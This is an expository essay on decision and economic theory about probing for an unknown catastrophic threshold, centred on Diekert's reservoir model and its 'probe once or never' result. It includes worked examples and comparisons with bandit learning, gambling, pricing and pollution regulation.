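# Exploring under the risk of catastrophe: why probing for a hidden danger is done early or not at all

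## An unknown threshold and what a safe step reveals

Exploration under the risk of catastrophe is a problem in economics and decision theory. Someone can gain by pushing an activity beyond the level already tried, but above some unknown higher level the gain turns into a permanent loss. Economists have studied the problem since the 1970s, mostly in relation to natural resources and the climate. Computer scientists have recently encountered it in their work on machines that learn by trial and error. Researchers in both fields ask how much to explore, and when.

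Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, illustrates the problem with a freshwater reservoir. Rain and snowmelt refill it every year, so its users can go on pumping at the present rate indefinitely. They would benefit from more water, but if the water table falls too low, salt water will seep in and ruin the reservoir for good. The geology is so complex that nobody can work out the level at which this would happen. Since salt water has never come in so far, the users can conclude only that the present rate is safe. They must decide whether to pump more and, if so, how much more and in how many steps. Diekert also considers competition among the users, but a single owner already faces most of the difficulty.

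### The parts of the problem

The level of activity is the amount of water the owner pumps in a year. The threshold, T, is the level beyond which salt water comes in. It is the same every year, but the owner does not know what it is. The safe level, s, is the highest level the owner has tried without harm. A probe is any increase in pumping above s, to s + d, where d is the size of the step.

If s + d exceeds T, the catastrophe follows. In general this is an irreversible loss; in Diekert's basic model, the reservoir yields nothing in any later year. The loss is the same however far the owner overshoots, since even a slightly salted reservoir is useless. It is also immediate, so one year without salt water proves the new level safe.

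The owner does have some idea of where the threshold might be, in the form of a probability distribution, the prior. Write F(x) for the probability that the threshold lies at or below x, and f(x) for the density at x. The survival probability is the chance that a step d from the safe level does not cross the threshold:

L_s(d) = [1 − F(s + d)] / [1 − F(s)]

The denominator is there because the owner already knows that the threshold is not below s. For very small steps it is handier to use the hazard rate, the chance per unit of further increase of meeting the threshold just ahead, given that the owner has not met it so far:

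h(s) = f(s) / [1 − F(s)]

With a hazard rate of 2, for example, raising the level by 0.01 carries a risk of about 2 percent. Diekert assumes that the hazard rate never falls as the safe level rises.

The last quantity is the discount factor, β, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next year's payoff relative to this year's. If an owner stays at s forever and earns u(s) every year, those payoffs are worth u(s) / (1 − β) today. That equals 20 years' payoff at β = 0.95 and 100 years' payoff at β = 0.99. A patient owner, with β near 1, therefore risks a very large sum with any probe.

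### Cutting off the prior

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the owner has safely reached 0.4. The threshold must then lie between 0.4 and 1, and is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. A further step of 0.1 covers a sixth of the range, so it has a one in six chance of causing catastrophe.

The owner takes the step and no salt water appears, so the threshold now lies between 0.5 and 1. Another step of 0.1 would cover a fifth of that range, so the risk has risen to one in five. In general, with this prior, the probability of surviving a step of size d from a safe level s is (1 − s − d) / (1 − s). The hazard rate is 1 / (1 − s), which rises from 1.67 at a safe level of 0.4 to 2 at 0.5. The next step is more dangerous even though the owner's average estimate of the threshold has risen from 0.7 to 0.75, because the threshold must be below 1 and the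 range left for it has shrunk. *The Economics of Tipping Points* (Li, Crépin and Lindahl, 2024) describes a climate model by Lemoine and Traeger that uses the same arithmetic. The threshold is a temperature, equally likely to be anywhere up to some maximum, and the risk in the coming period is the planned warming divided by the distance remaining to that maximum.

The step does not tell the owner where in the remaining range the threshold lies, and this matters more than what it does reveal. A threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 was as likely as one between 0.9 and 1 before the step, and the two are still equally likely after it. The owner has only ruled out the range from 0.4 to 0.5 and spread its probability evenly over the rest. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, call this a simple truncation of the prior, and Diekert calls it "affirmative" learning. "Yes-or-no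 learning" is perhaps a plainer name, since the owner finds out whether the new level is safe but never how near the threshold is.

Diekert's everyday example is a balloon. People who have blown up many balloons have a fair idea of what size is safe, and that experience is their prior. They can learn more about the balloon in hand only by continuing to blow. The example assumes that nothing more can be learned from other balloons, which Diekert defends for cases where people have exhausted the lessons of similar resources. This assumption is strong for an actual reservoir, where a geologist with a drill might learn a good deal without pumping anything.

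An owner who keeps lowering the water table gathers information every year, but Tsur and Zemel (2012) observe in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources* that this gives no reason to revise the original plan. Each step either triggers the catastrophe, after which there is nothing left to plan, or does not, in which case the owner learns only what the plan for the next step already assumed.

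### Why ordinary trial and error does not help

Most of the theory of learning by trial and error grew out of a different problem, the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A player repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown payoffs. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe the difficulty as a balance between staying with the option that has given the highest payoffs and exploring others that might give higher ones.

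The statistician Herbert Robbins gave an early version of the problem with two coins of unknown bias and a prize of $1 for every head. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks to it may lose up to 50 cents a toss, on average, compared with someone who knows which coin is better. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, showed that keeping the coin after heads and switching after tails reduces the worst long-run loss to 17.2 cents a toss. Another rule eliminates the long-run loss per toss. The player keeps returning to each coin at increasingly rare scheduled tosses, and on every other toss uses the coin with the better average so far.

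This works because each toss is a noisy sample, and more samples give a better estimate. A cruder rule in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) is to try every option N times, then stay with whichever looks best. The loss per round after the trial phase is inversely proportional to the square root of N, so four times as many trials cut it in half. Results during the trial phase are terrible, but the phase ends and the player is still there to use what it revealed.

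Very little of this applies to the reservoir. One year of pumping at 0.5 shows whether 0.5 is safe, and ten more years at 0.5 add no information because there is no average to estimate more precisely. This makes the problem different, and the harm a mistake can do makes it worse. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that nearly all theorists of sequential decisions assume errors are recoverable, and that in bandit problems they do so by bounding the payoffs. The usual measure of performance is regret, the difference between what the learner earns and what the best policy would have earned. If no single round can add more than a fixed amount of regret, a bad early round has little effect on the average over thousands of later ones, so the learner can try everything.

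Liaw and Plaut remove the bound. In each round their learner sees a situation and either does nothing, for a payoff of zero, or acts, which can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that similar situations have similar payoffs, so disaster can occur only in situations very unlike familiar ones. If the learner meets very unfamiliar situations so often that the average distance from familiar ones is infinite, then some pattern of payoffs gives infinite expected regret to every rule that always acts in the first round, and no later success can make up for it. The condition is extreme, but standard methods begin by trying every option at least once, whatever the situation.

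Even bounded losses can cause this problem if they are permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the simplest case "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high payoffs forever, the other leads to low payoffs forever, and the learner has no way to tell which is which before choosing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains a similar example, credited to Marcus Hutter, with two worlds that differ only in which action has which effect. Whatever the learner does, its regret grows linearly with time in one of the two worlds. Robbins's rule with the sparse tosses would do especially badly where a wrong choice is irreversible, because it keeps trying every option forever and so must eventually make that choice.

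The owner of the reservoir is somewhat better placed than a learner facing Heaven or Hell. The owner has a safe level to fall back on and a prior, and so can weigh a one-in-six chance of ruin against the value of more water. The computer scientists want a guarantee that holds in every possible world, and none exists without further assumptions. Diekert asks only which choice has the best expected payoff given the owner's beliefs. That question always has an answer, though the answer is only as good as the beliefs.

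### From cakes to aquifers

Two economists published models of this kind of danger in 1976, and the difference between their models has recurred in the literature since. Cropper's *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (1976) analysed two cases. In one, a society that uses nuclear energy accumulates radioactive waste, and disaster strikes when the stock of waste exceeds a critical level. That level takes a new random value at every moment, so a stock that was harmless yesterday may cause disaster today. In the other, the society mines a resource whose total amount is fixed but unknown, and which cannot be replaced once it runs out. Murray Kemp treated this second problem in a more general form the same year, and economists know it as the problem of eating a cake of unknown size.

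Unlike the reservoir, the cake exposes its eater to risk with every slice, because each one brings total consumption to an untried level. The only way to avoid the risk is to stop eating. Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, add a safe way to continue by studying an aquifer that refills. They describe the danger in terms of a falling stock of water and Diekert in terms of rising use, but the logic is the same. Salt water can intrude only when the stock drops below the lowest level on record, so an owner who takes out no more than flows in can go on forever without risk.

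Tsur and Zemel found that when the owner knows the threshold, the best plan leads to the same stock level from any starting point. When the owner does not know it, there can be an interval of levels at which the best plan is to stay put, so the final level depends on the starting level. This interval is a stopping region, the set of safe levels from which no further probe is worth its risk. It includes levels at which more pumping would be worthwhile if the owner knew where the threshold was.

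This reasoning does not apply to a hazard that persists whatever one does. In their 2012 review, Tsur and Zemel use "ignorance" uncertainty for a threshold that is fixed but unknown, and "exogenous" uncertainty for events that depend on chance, such as weather that determines whether a polluted lake breeds disease. With an unknown threshold, the hazard drops to zero as soon as the owner holds the resource at its current level. With a constant outside hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through a century is about 37 percent, and catastrophe is certain in the long run. Diekert considers this unrealistic for most resources, because it makes disaster inevitable even if all extraction stops.

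These two kinds of danger can lead to nearly opposite advice. In an example from Li and colleagues, an asteroid that nobody can deflect is a reason to consume more now, because the risk acts like extra impatience. A threshold that people can avoid by keeping still is a reason to keep still, at least for anyone who already has much to lose. Work in both traditions uses the term "hazard rate", which hides the difference. Liski and Salanié describe one approach as treating the catastrophe as certain to come, and the other as treating it as certainly avoided so far. Many real dangers probably have elements of both. Diekert suggests counting random shocks unrelated to the level of use as part of the discount factor, which leaves the threshold problem unchanged.

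### Four ways to proceed

Diekert advises the owner of the reservoir to probe once, at the start, or never. Related advice appears in older work, including a 1965 book by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage on when gamblers should expose themselves to chance in as few rounds as possible. Other economists have found reasons to advance in many small steps, for instance where a larger overshoot does more damage. Liski and Salanié show that it can be right to stop probing and resume later if the harm takes time to appear. Some would rather learn about the danger without probing. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) suggests that the difficulty of learning about an action without trying it may explain why there is so little theory of irreversible mistakes. One answer in that paper, and in later work by Plaut and colleagues, is to ask someone who already knows.

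## The case for one probe at the start, or none

Diekert derives the advice to probe once or never from a model with a single owner, who wants to maximize the sum of discounted yearly payoffs. Using an amount c for a year gives a payoff u(c), which rises with c, though each extra unit adds no more than the one before it. At the start of each year the owner chooses a step d, which may be zero, and uses s + d for the whole year. The owner learns only afterwards whether the threshold lay below that level, and so receives the full payoff u(s + d) for that year even if the step crossed it.

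Write V(s) for the value of a reservoir with safe level s to an owner who acts as well as possible from then on:

V(s) = max over d of { u(s + d) + β L_s(d) V(s + d) }

This year's payoff is certain, and everything later depends on surviving the step. The equation is awkward because V appears on both sides, so Diekert works backwards from the end. An owner who has stopped for good at a level x has a reservoir worth u(x) / (1 − β). The value of taking one last step d from s, and then stopping, is therefore

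v(d; s) = u(s + d) + β L_s(d) u(s + d) / (1 − β)

In Diekert's example, the payoff is the square root of the amount used, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the discount factor β is 0.8. A steady payoff forever is therefore worth five years' payoff. Suppose the safe level is 0.2. An owner who never probes gets 5 × √0.2, or 2.236. The best single step is 0.2, which doubles water use to 0.4. The probability of surviving that step is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so its value is √0.4 × (1 + 4 × 0.75), or 2.530. The owner should accept a one in four chance of ruin in return for a yearly payoff 41 percent higher. Diekert admits that a β of 0.8 implies unreasonable impatience, which also makes the owner more willing to take this risk. He chose it to make the effects of competition easier to see.

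### Why waiting does not pay

An owner who stays at s for a year learns nothing and so faces the same choice a year later. If staying is best this year, it is also best in every later year.

The remaining plan is to stay for a while and probe later. Let W be the value of the best plan that begins with a step now. Postponing that plan by a year gives u(s) + βW. Suppose W is greater than u(s) / (1 − β), the value of never probing. Then (1 − β)W is greater than u(s), so W is greater than u(s) + βW, and the owner should start now. If W is less than the value of never probing, then by the same algebra never starting is better than starting late. A year's delay always gives a value between those of starting now and never starting. In the example, it gives 0.447 + 0.8 × 2.530 = 2.471, which is better than never probing and worse than probing at once.

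### Why splitting the step does not pay

Survival probabilities multiply. For a step a followed by a step b,

L_s(a) × L_{s+a}(b) = L_s(a + b)

because the numerator of one fraction is the denominator of the other. The chance of getting safely from 0.2 to 0.3 is 7/8, and the chance of then getting from 0.3 to 0.4 is 6/7. Their product is 3/4, the same as for the single leap. Ten steps of 0.02 also give 3/4. In an earlier version of the paper, Diekert compares the problem to walking towards a cliff in pitch darkness, where splitting a given distance into several steps does not make it any safer.

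Diekert's intuition for his result is that the owner should reach the final level as soon as possible, because the total risk is the same either way and the owner prefers benefits early. This is a good intuition, but it leaves out the timing of the risk. An owner who makes a single leap takes all of the risk in the first year, while one who goes by way of 0.3 postpones part of it and so is more likely to still have water in the second year. Discounting favors the leap by giving more weight to early benefits, but it also favors the slower route by giving less weight to postponed losses.

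The two plans compare as follows, with all payoffs discounted to the present.

| | One step to 0.4 | Two steps, 0.3 then 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.632 (uses 0.4 for certain) | 0.548 (uses 0.3 for certain) |
| Year 2 | 0.379 (uses 0.4 with probability 0.75) | 0.443 (uses 0.4 with probability 0.875) |
| Year 3 onwards | 1.518 | 1.518 |
| Total | 2.530 | 2.508 |

The leap gains 0.085 in the first year and loses 0.063 in the second. From the third year on the plans are identical, because the chance of having avoided ruin is the same under both, and so is the level of use if ruin has been avoided. This also depends on ruin being equally bad however far the owner overshoots. The leap comes out slightly ahead here, but with other numbers the second-year loss might be larger than the first-year gain, a possibility Diekert has to rule out.

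He does so in the appendix. For any start s, intermediate level m and final level x, going directly to x rather than pausing at m gains u(x) − u(m) in the first year. In the second year it loses β u(x) times the probability, judged from s, that the threshold lies between m and x, because a threshold in that range has already ruined an owner who went directly to x but not one who paused at m.

The proof depends on asking why the owner at m would take the second step at all. It must be better than staying at m forever:

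u(m) / (1 − β) < u(x) + β L_m(x − m) u(x) / (1 − β)

Multiplying by 1 − β and rearranging gives

u(x) − u(m) > β [1 − L_m(x − m)] u(x)

The left side is the first-year gain from leaping. The right side is the second-year cost calculated with the probability of crossing between m and x as judged from m, when the owner already knows that m is safe. Judged from s, that probability is smaller, because the threshold might instead lie between s and m. In the example, the chance that the threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.4 is one in seven for an owner at 0.3 but one in eight for an owner at 0.2. The actual second-year cost is therefore smaller than the right side, so the gain exceeds it too.

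So the owner should combine the second step with the first if it is worth taking, and drop it otherwise, which means no two-step plan can be the best. A ten-step plan can't be the best either, because the owner can improve it by merging the last two steps, then the last two of the remaining nine, and so on. In the example, ten equal steps to 0.4 are worth 2.413.

Plans with infinitely many steps have no last step to merge. Diekert briefly argues that an impatient owner gains nothing from approaching a level forever without reaching it. To confirm this, suppose the owner follows an endless plan for n years and then stays put. The owner loses at most the value of using the whole reservoir from year n onwards, which discounting shrinks towards zero as n grows. The shortened plan has finitely many steps, so it is no better than the best plan with one step or none. Since the loss from shortening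 can be made as small as we like, the endless plan is no better than that plan either.

Leaping is still better without the free year of water that the owner enjoys even after crossing the threshold. Diekert checks this alternative, in which the owner must survive the step before using any water. A step to x is then worth L_s(x − s) u(x) / (1 − β), so the owner chooses the level with the highest product of payoff and survival probability. In the example that level is one third, whatever the discount factor.

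### Where to stop

To find the best last step, Diekert sets the derivative of its value to zero:

u'(s + d) + [β / (1 − β)] × [L_s'(d) u(s + d) + L_s(d) u'(s + d)] = 0

At the edge of the stopping region the best step has just shrunk to nothing, so d is zero. A step of zero is certain to be safe, so L_s(0) = 1. The survival probability falls at the hazard rate as the step begins to grow, so L_s'(0) = −h(s). Putting these in and multiplying by 1 − β leaves

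u'(s) = β h(s) u(s)

A tiny increase in use adds u'(s) per unit to every year's payoff, including this year's. With probability h(s) per unit, it destroys the whole payoff u(s), but only from next year on, which is why β appears in the formula. The owner should keep increasing use as long as the certain gain exceeds the expected loss.

Dividing both sides by u(s) turns this into a comparison of percentages. At a safe level of 0.2, raising use by 0.01 increases the payoff by about 2.5 percent and carries a risk of about 1.25 percent, or 1 percent after discounting, so a probe is worthwhile. At a safe level of 0.5, the gain falls to 1 percent and the discounted risk rises to 1.6 percent, so the owner should not probe. The gain and the discounted risk are equal where 1 / (2s) = 0.8 / (1 − s), which gives a safe level of 1/2.6, or about 0.385. This agrees with Diekert's general solution for square-root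 payoffs, A / (1 + 2β), where A is the highest possible threshold.

His appendix prints the condition with an extra factor of 1 / (1 − β) on the right. This is evidently an error, because it would put the edge of the stopping region at 0.111, which conflicts with the solution in the body of the paper. Anyone using the printed formula at β = 0.8 would overstate the loss from risk by a factor of five.

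Diekert assumes that the hazard rate never falls, which guarantees that the stopping region has a single edge. As the safe level s rises, u'(s) cannot increase, h(s) cannot decrease, and u(s) always increases. So once the risk outweighs the gain, it does so at every higher level too. The argument against splitting a step does not use the assumption about the hazard rate, so it also holds for hazard rates that rise and fall.

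The position of the edge depends heavily on how bad ruin is. In the example, a ruined reservoir yields zero, the same as using no water, so an owner at 0.2 has fairly little to lose. Suppose instead that ruin gives the owner a payoff of −1 every year from then on, a loss as large as the whole reservoir's yield in a good year. The owner then risks losing u(s) + 1 each year, and the stopping condition becomes u'(s) = β h(s) [u(s) + 1]. This moves the edge down from 0.385 to 0.148. The owner at 0.2, who should have taken a 25 percent risk of ruin under the original payoffs, should now never probe. The proof that one step beats several still applies, with every payoff measured relative to the payoff from ruin. A decision-maker can therefore be confident that any probe should come at once, but still be very unsure whether to probe at all.

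### Why the step shrinks as the safe level rises

For square-root payoffs and a uniform prior from 0 to 1, Diekert's formula for the best step is

d = [1 − (1 + 2β)s] / (3β)

At β = 0.8 it gives these results:

| Safe level | Best step | New level | Risk of catastrophe | Value of probing | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 42% | 2.152 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.308 | 0.408 | 34% | 2.319 | 1.581 |
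| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 25% | 2.530 | 2.236 |
| 0.3 | 0.092 | 0.392 | 13% | 2.801 | 2.739 |
| 0.385 | 0 | 0.385 | 0% | 3.101 | 3.101 |

In Diekert's model, an owner whose safe level is zero takes the largest step and accepts a 42 percent risk of ruin. An owner whose safe level is 0.3 takes a small step and gains little from it. A higher safe level leaves less to gain from a further increase and more to lose if it goes wrong.

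Proposition 3 in Diekert's paper states that the best step shrinks in this way for other payoff functions and priors too, as long as the hazard rate never falls. He proves it by differentiating the condition for the best step, which takes about a page. A shorter argument also explains a curious feature of the table, that an owner who starts lower ends up higher. Take the value of a single step to a new level x and multiply it by 1 − F(s), the prior probability that the threshold lies above s. This does not change which x is best, and it gives

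[1 − F(s)] u(x) + [β / (1 − β)] × [1 − F(x)] u(x)

The starting level, s, appears only in the weight on this year's payoff. That payoff is the only part of the sum that always rises with x, because the owner collects it whether or not the step crosses the threshold. Raising s reduces its weight, so the best x falls. The step, x − s, therefore shrinks by more than s rises.

A reservoir owner who leaps from a very low level may well cross the threshold early in the leap. Going further then does no additional harm and provides more water for the one remaining year. An owner who starts close to the edge of the stopping region has less reason to expect an early crossing.

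This also shows why an owner who survives the probe doesn't want another. An owner who starts at 0.385, the edge of the stopping region, ends at 0.385. Anyone who starts lower ends at 0.385 or higher, which is inside the region, where staying is best.

Diekert concedes that users of real resources seldom raise the level once and then either ruin the resource or use it steadily from then on. He suggests that many things missing from the model obscure this pattern. One of them is that people often cannot make the whole increase at once. If something limits the size of each year's increase, the owner takes the largest possible step every year until one step can cover the remaining distance. With a limit of 0.1, an owner at 0.2 goes to 0.3 and then to 0.392. A single unrestricted increase would reach 0.4, so the limit makes the plan slightly more cautious, but it gives the owner no reason to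 wait between steps.

### The same result when the level can only creep up

Liski and Salanié restate a result of Tsur and Zemel for a stock, Q, that changes continuously and at a limited speed, such as global temperature or the pollution in a lake. Catastrophe follows as soon as the stock passes an unknown threshold.

Let g(Q) be the net benefit per unit of raising the stock slightly and then holding it there, leaving catastrophe aside. Liski and Salanié assume that g falls as the stock grows. Let D(Q) be the damage, the difference between the value of staying at Q forever and the value of what remains after a catastrophe. Allowing for the risk, the net benefit of a slight increase is

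g(Q) − h(Q) D(Q)

What to do depends on two levels of the stock. A planner with no catastrophe to fear would aim for Q_N, where g(Q) is zero. At the other level, Q_E, the benefit g(Q) equals the expected damage h(Q) D(Q). Q_E is lower than Q_N because fear of a catastrophe makes the planner stop sooner.

A planner who starts below Q_E should let the stock rise to Q_E and hold it there. A planner who starts above Q_N should bring the stock down to Q_N, because a stock that large does more harm than good even without a catastrophe. Anywhere between them, the planner should leave the stock where it is. Raising it would not be worth the risk, and lowering it would give up benefits without gaining any safety, since the present level has already proved safe. Tsur and Zemel, in *Accounting for global warming risks*, found the same kind of band for atmospheric pollution as for the aquifer.

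Two countries with the same preferences and beliefs may therefore be right to keep pollution at quite different levels forever, only because one had polluted more before it began to plan.

A gradual climb to Q_E follows the same logic as a single leap. It begins immediately, has no pauses and, if it succeeds, ends for good. The stopping rules also match. If the payoff depends only on the level and ruin is worth nothing, the condition for Q_E reduces to u'(Q) = h(Q) u(Q), which is Diekert's condition with β equal to 1. Discounting drops out because the loss begins as soon as the stock crosses the threshold, not a year later. In the reservoir example, this puts the edge at one third, the level the owner also chose when survival had to come before use. A planner who starts below the edge has no reason to go past it, because there is no free year of water.

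### Gamblers, sellers and regulators

Similar conclusions appear in problems with no reservoir, and sometimes no catastrophe. The oldest example is Dubins and Savage's work on gambling. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Primitive Casinos* (Chen, Shepp and colleagues, 2005) illustrates it with a man who has $20,000 and will die at dawn unless he repays a loan shark $100,000. Dubins and Savage showed that if the odds are fair or worse, no strategy gives him a better chance than bold play, which means always staking everything he has, or just what he needs to reach the target if that is less. On an American roulette wheel, where a bet on red wins 18 times in 38, bold play gives him about a 17 percent chance of survival, compared with about 1 in 5,000 if he bets $1,000 at a time.

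The gambler's reason for boldness differs from the reservoir owner's. The casino takes a cut of every bet, so a long series of small bets costs him more in total, whereas small steps towards a threshold carry no more total risk than a large one. Urgency alone does not justify boldness, so the advantage of acting sooner had to be proved for the gambler, as it did for the reservoir owner. In earlier work, Chen, Shepp and a third author found that bold play is not always best when the debt grows with every bet, although such growth would seem to make haste more desirable. For example, bold play is not best for a bet that pays two to one at unfavourable odds if the debt grows by between 50 and 200 percent with each bet. Chen and colleagues proved that it remains best if a win pays no more than the stake and the chance of winning is at most one half.

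Riley and Zeckhauser's *Optimal Selling Strategies* (1983) studies a seller who meets buyers one at a time and does not know how much each will pay. Asking too much loses the sale, whether the price is slightly or far too high. If the seller can make a binding commitment and the buyers are risk-neutral, the best strategy is to quote each buyer a single take-it-or-leave-it price. When there is no later customer and the unsold good is worth nothing, the best price is the one that maximises price times the chance that the buyer accepts. The reservoir owner who must survive before using any water solves the same problem, with payoff in place of price.

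The case against haggling, however, depends on buyers turning down a high price because they expect a lower one to follow. An aquifer has no such expectations, so this part of the argument does not carry over. The selling result also may not hold when buyers are risk-averse. *When to Haggle* (Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser, 2001) showed that the seller may then do better to make an offer and, if the buyer refuses, to make a second one with some probability below one.

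The closest related model comes from pollution regulation. *Dynamic Quotas with Learning* (Karp and Costello, 2000) describes a regulator who sets a yearly limit on a firm's emissions without knowing what it costs the firm to reduce them. If the firm emits less than the limit, the regulator can work out the cost exactly. If the firm emits up to the limit, the regulator learns only that the firm would have emitted more if allowed. This is yes-or-no learning, as with the reservoir.

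Karp and Costello proved that the regulator should experiment in the first period or never. They show that when a plan has two experiments left, the regulator does better to skip the smaller limit and try the larger one immediately. If the firm's preferred emissions lie below both limits, either experiment reveals them at the same cost. If they lie between the two, the larger limit reveals them sooner. If they lie above both, the regulator learns just as much without the cost of the extra experiment. *Dynamic Taxes and Quotas with Learning*, a later version, keeps this result and adds that a tax on emissions would reveal the firm's cost within one period.

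Here the discovery is welcome and nothing irreversible happens, so catastrophe cannot explain the rule. Karp and Costello give two reasons for it. First, even a small experiment causes a sizeable loss, because the regulator must raise the limit well above its best short-run level to have any chance of learning something. Second, once the limit is too generous to restrain the firm, raising it further does no additional harm. The reservoir owner faces no such fixed loss, since a tiny step carries only a tiny risk, yet Diekert reaches the same conclusion. This suggests that the second reason, that overshooting by more does no more harm, is the more important. Karp and Costello contrast their regulator with a planner in a model by the economist Rafael Rob. That planner expands production capacity gradually to discover the size of a market, and loses money on every unit of capacity beyond that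 size.

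## The case for many small steps

Dividing an increase into small steps does not make it safer if each step shows only whether the new level is safe. Small steps are therefore better only in models that differ from the reservoir in some other way. A large mistake may do more harm than a small one, large steps may be impossible, people may be able to repair the damage, or the level already reached may keep producing information.

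### When a larger overshoot does more harm

According to Diekert, capacity expands gradually in Rafael Rob's 1991 model because building more than the market can use is very costly, while building too little only means having to try again.

Suppose a market can absorb four factories, but a planner knows only that the limit is somewhere from one to ten. If the planner builds ten at once, six will sit idle. Building one a year reveals the limit at the fifth factory, so only one sits idle. Small steps don't prevent overbuilding here, but they make it much cheaper. Competing firms expand even more slowly, because whoever builds first pays for a discovery that rivals can use for free.

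The once-or-never proof assumes that ruin is equally bad however far the owner overshoots. Comparing an owner who goes straight from s to x with one who pauses for a year at m on the way shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

If the threshold lies above m, the pause merely postpones the second step, and a step worth taking at all is worth taking a year sooner. If the threshold lies between s and m, both owners cross it in the first year. When ruin leaves nothing behind, the one who leaped is still better off, having at least used more water that year. But suppose something does remain, and call its value W(x) when the crossing happened at level x. The leap then gains u(x) − u(m) in the first year and loses β[W(m) − W(x)] afterwards. Pausing can be the better plan only if

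β [W(m) − W(x)] > u(x) − u(m)

The extra damage from the longer step must exceed one year's extra payoff, so it is not enough for damage to grow with the overshoot. Diekert uses a different argument to reach the same conclusion, that probing becomes gradual only if the value left after the catastrophe falls steeply enough as the level rises.

His example is a reservoir that stops refilling once the owner crosses the threshold, but whose remaining water is still usable. With a total volume of 1, an owner who crosses at level x has 1 − x left to spread over all later years. For square-root payoffs, the best way of spreading it gives

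W(x) = √[(1 − x) / (1 − β²)]

Diekert compares an impatient owner (β = 0.75) with a patient one (β = 0.95) and finds that the impatient owner covers a much larger share of the eventual distance in the first step. Solving his equations for a safe level of 0.2, with the threshold equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, gives the following plans.

| | β = 0.75 | β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Level in year 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
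| Level in year 2 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Level in year 3 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Final level | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Share of the distance covered in year 1 | 95% | 75% |
| Total risk of crossing the threshold | 39% | 25% |

The difference comes from how each owner values the leftover water. Near the final level, the patient owner loses about 2.5 times as much from a little more overshoot as the extra water is worth that year. The ratio is only about 1.2 for the impatient owner, who therefore has barely any reason to hold back.

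The leftover water also makes both owners willing to take more risk before stopping. The edge of the stopping region rises from 0.40 to 0.51 for the impatient owner and from 0.34 to 0.40 for the patient one. The first step is no smaller than it would be if ruin left nothing, but further small steps now follow it. The total risk rises from 28 to 39 percent for the impatient owner and from 18 to 25 percent for the patient one.

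The example shows that small steps can be optimal, but the patient owner gains surprisingly little from them. The best single leap, to 0.39, falls short of the gradual plan's value by less than 0.1 percent. Either plan is worth about 14 percent more than staying at 0.2. Small steps would matter more if the damage were steeper, as they presumably do for someone with six idle factories.

A larger overshoot also may not always leave people worse off. Diekert mentions that in a warming world, a larger stock of capital goes with heavier use of fossil fuels but also cushions the economy against a sudden change in the climate. Anyone who defends small steps on these grounds needs to show that the damage grows fast with the overshoot.

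### When a large step is out of reach

The proof also assumes that the owner can move to any level immediately. With a cap on each year's increase, the owner takes several steps instead of one large one, and Diekert finds the same when the amount of available water grows over time.

In the original example, β is 0.8 and a ruined reservoir is worth nothing. Suppose an owner at 0.2 can go up to 0.25 in the first year, 0.30 in the second, 0.35 in the third and 0.40 in the fourth. The owner goes to the limit in each of the first three years, but only to about 0.388 in the fourth.

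The first three of the four increases were as large as possible, though an observer might see four modest steps and take them for caution. The risk is about 23.5 percent, slightly lower than the 25 percent for a single leap to 0.4, but only because the owner stops at 0.388. A single step to 0.388 would carry exactly the same risk.

Large steps are sometimes possible but expensive, for instance because they mean scrapping equipment early. Avoiding that expense may be a good reason to go slowly, but it has nothing to do with the threshold.

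A prominent climate model seems to support gradual probing. In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) simulate a policymaker who does not know where the climate's tipping point lies and learns about it over many periods by observing how the system responds in each one. Diekert suggests that the learning takes many periods because damage in the model grows with the overshoot, as in Rob's, and because the economy cannot adjust its capital instantly and without cost, which in effect limits the size of each step.

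Lemoine and Traeger's description of tipping as an irreversible change in how the climate system behaves fits the first reason well. In their model, the cost comes from the policymaker's response to the changed system rather than from a fixed penalty, so it can depend on conditions when the change occurs. The second reason is also plausible, because a policymaker who gets news every period from a slowly changing system will learn slowly whether or not slow learning is desirable. To tell how much each reason contributes, one would have to run the model with the other removed.

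Their main results concern how far to go and have little bearing on the number of steps. The possibility of tipping makes the optimal carbon tax rise more strongly over time and lowers the optimal peak in warming by up to 0.5°C. The lower peak reduces the risk because the world explores less of the dangerous range, which would also be true if it reached that peak in a single step.

### When people can repair the damage

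*Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold* (Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello, 2014) keeps the fixed but unknown threshold but drops the assumption of irreversibility. A manager chooses a pollution level each period. Pollution above the threshold does damage, which the manager can reverse at some cost.

When the damage can be repaired, crossing the threshold is useful because it helps the manager locate it. Suppose the threshold lies between 0.4 and 1. The manager tries 0.7, sees damage, repairs it and now knows that the threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.7. A trial at 0.55 would halve the range again, whatever its result. The owner of the reservoir would learn just as much from crossing at 0.7, but would lose the reservoir and so could not use the information to manage it.

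Groeneveld and colleagues found by computation that the best sequence of experiments can cross the same threshold several times before the manager stops. Diekert cites their model as one in which the upper limit of the manager's range changes only once. A further crossing at a lower level would change it again, so his description probably applies only to some cases. When repair is expensive, the manager should stop at the same point whether there are endless decisions ahead or only two, which suggests that the prospect of further experiments then matters little.

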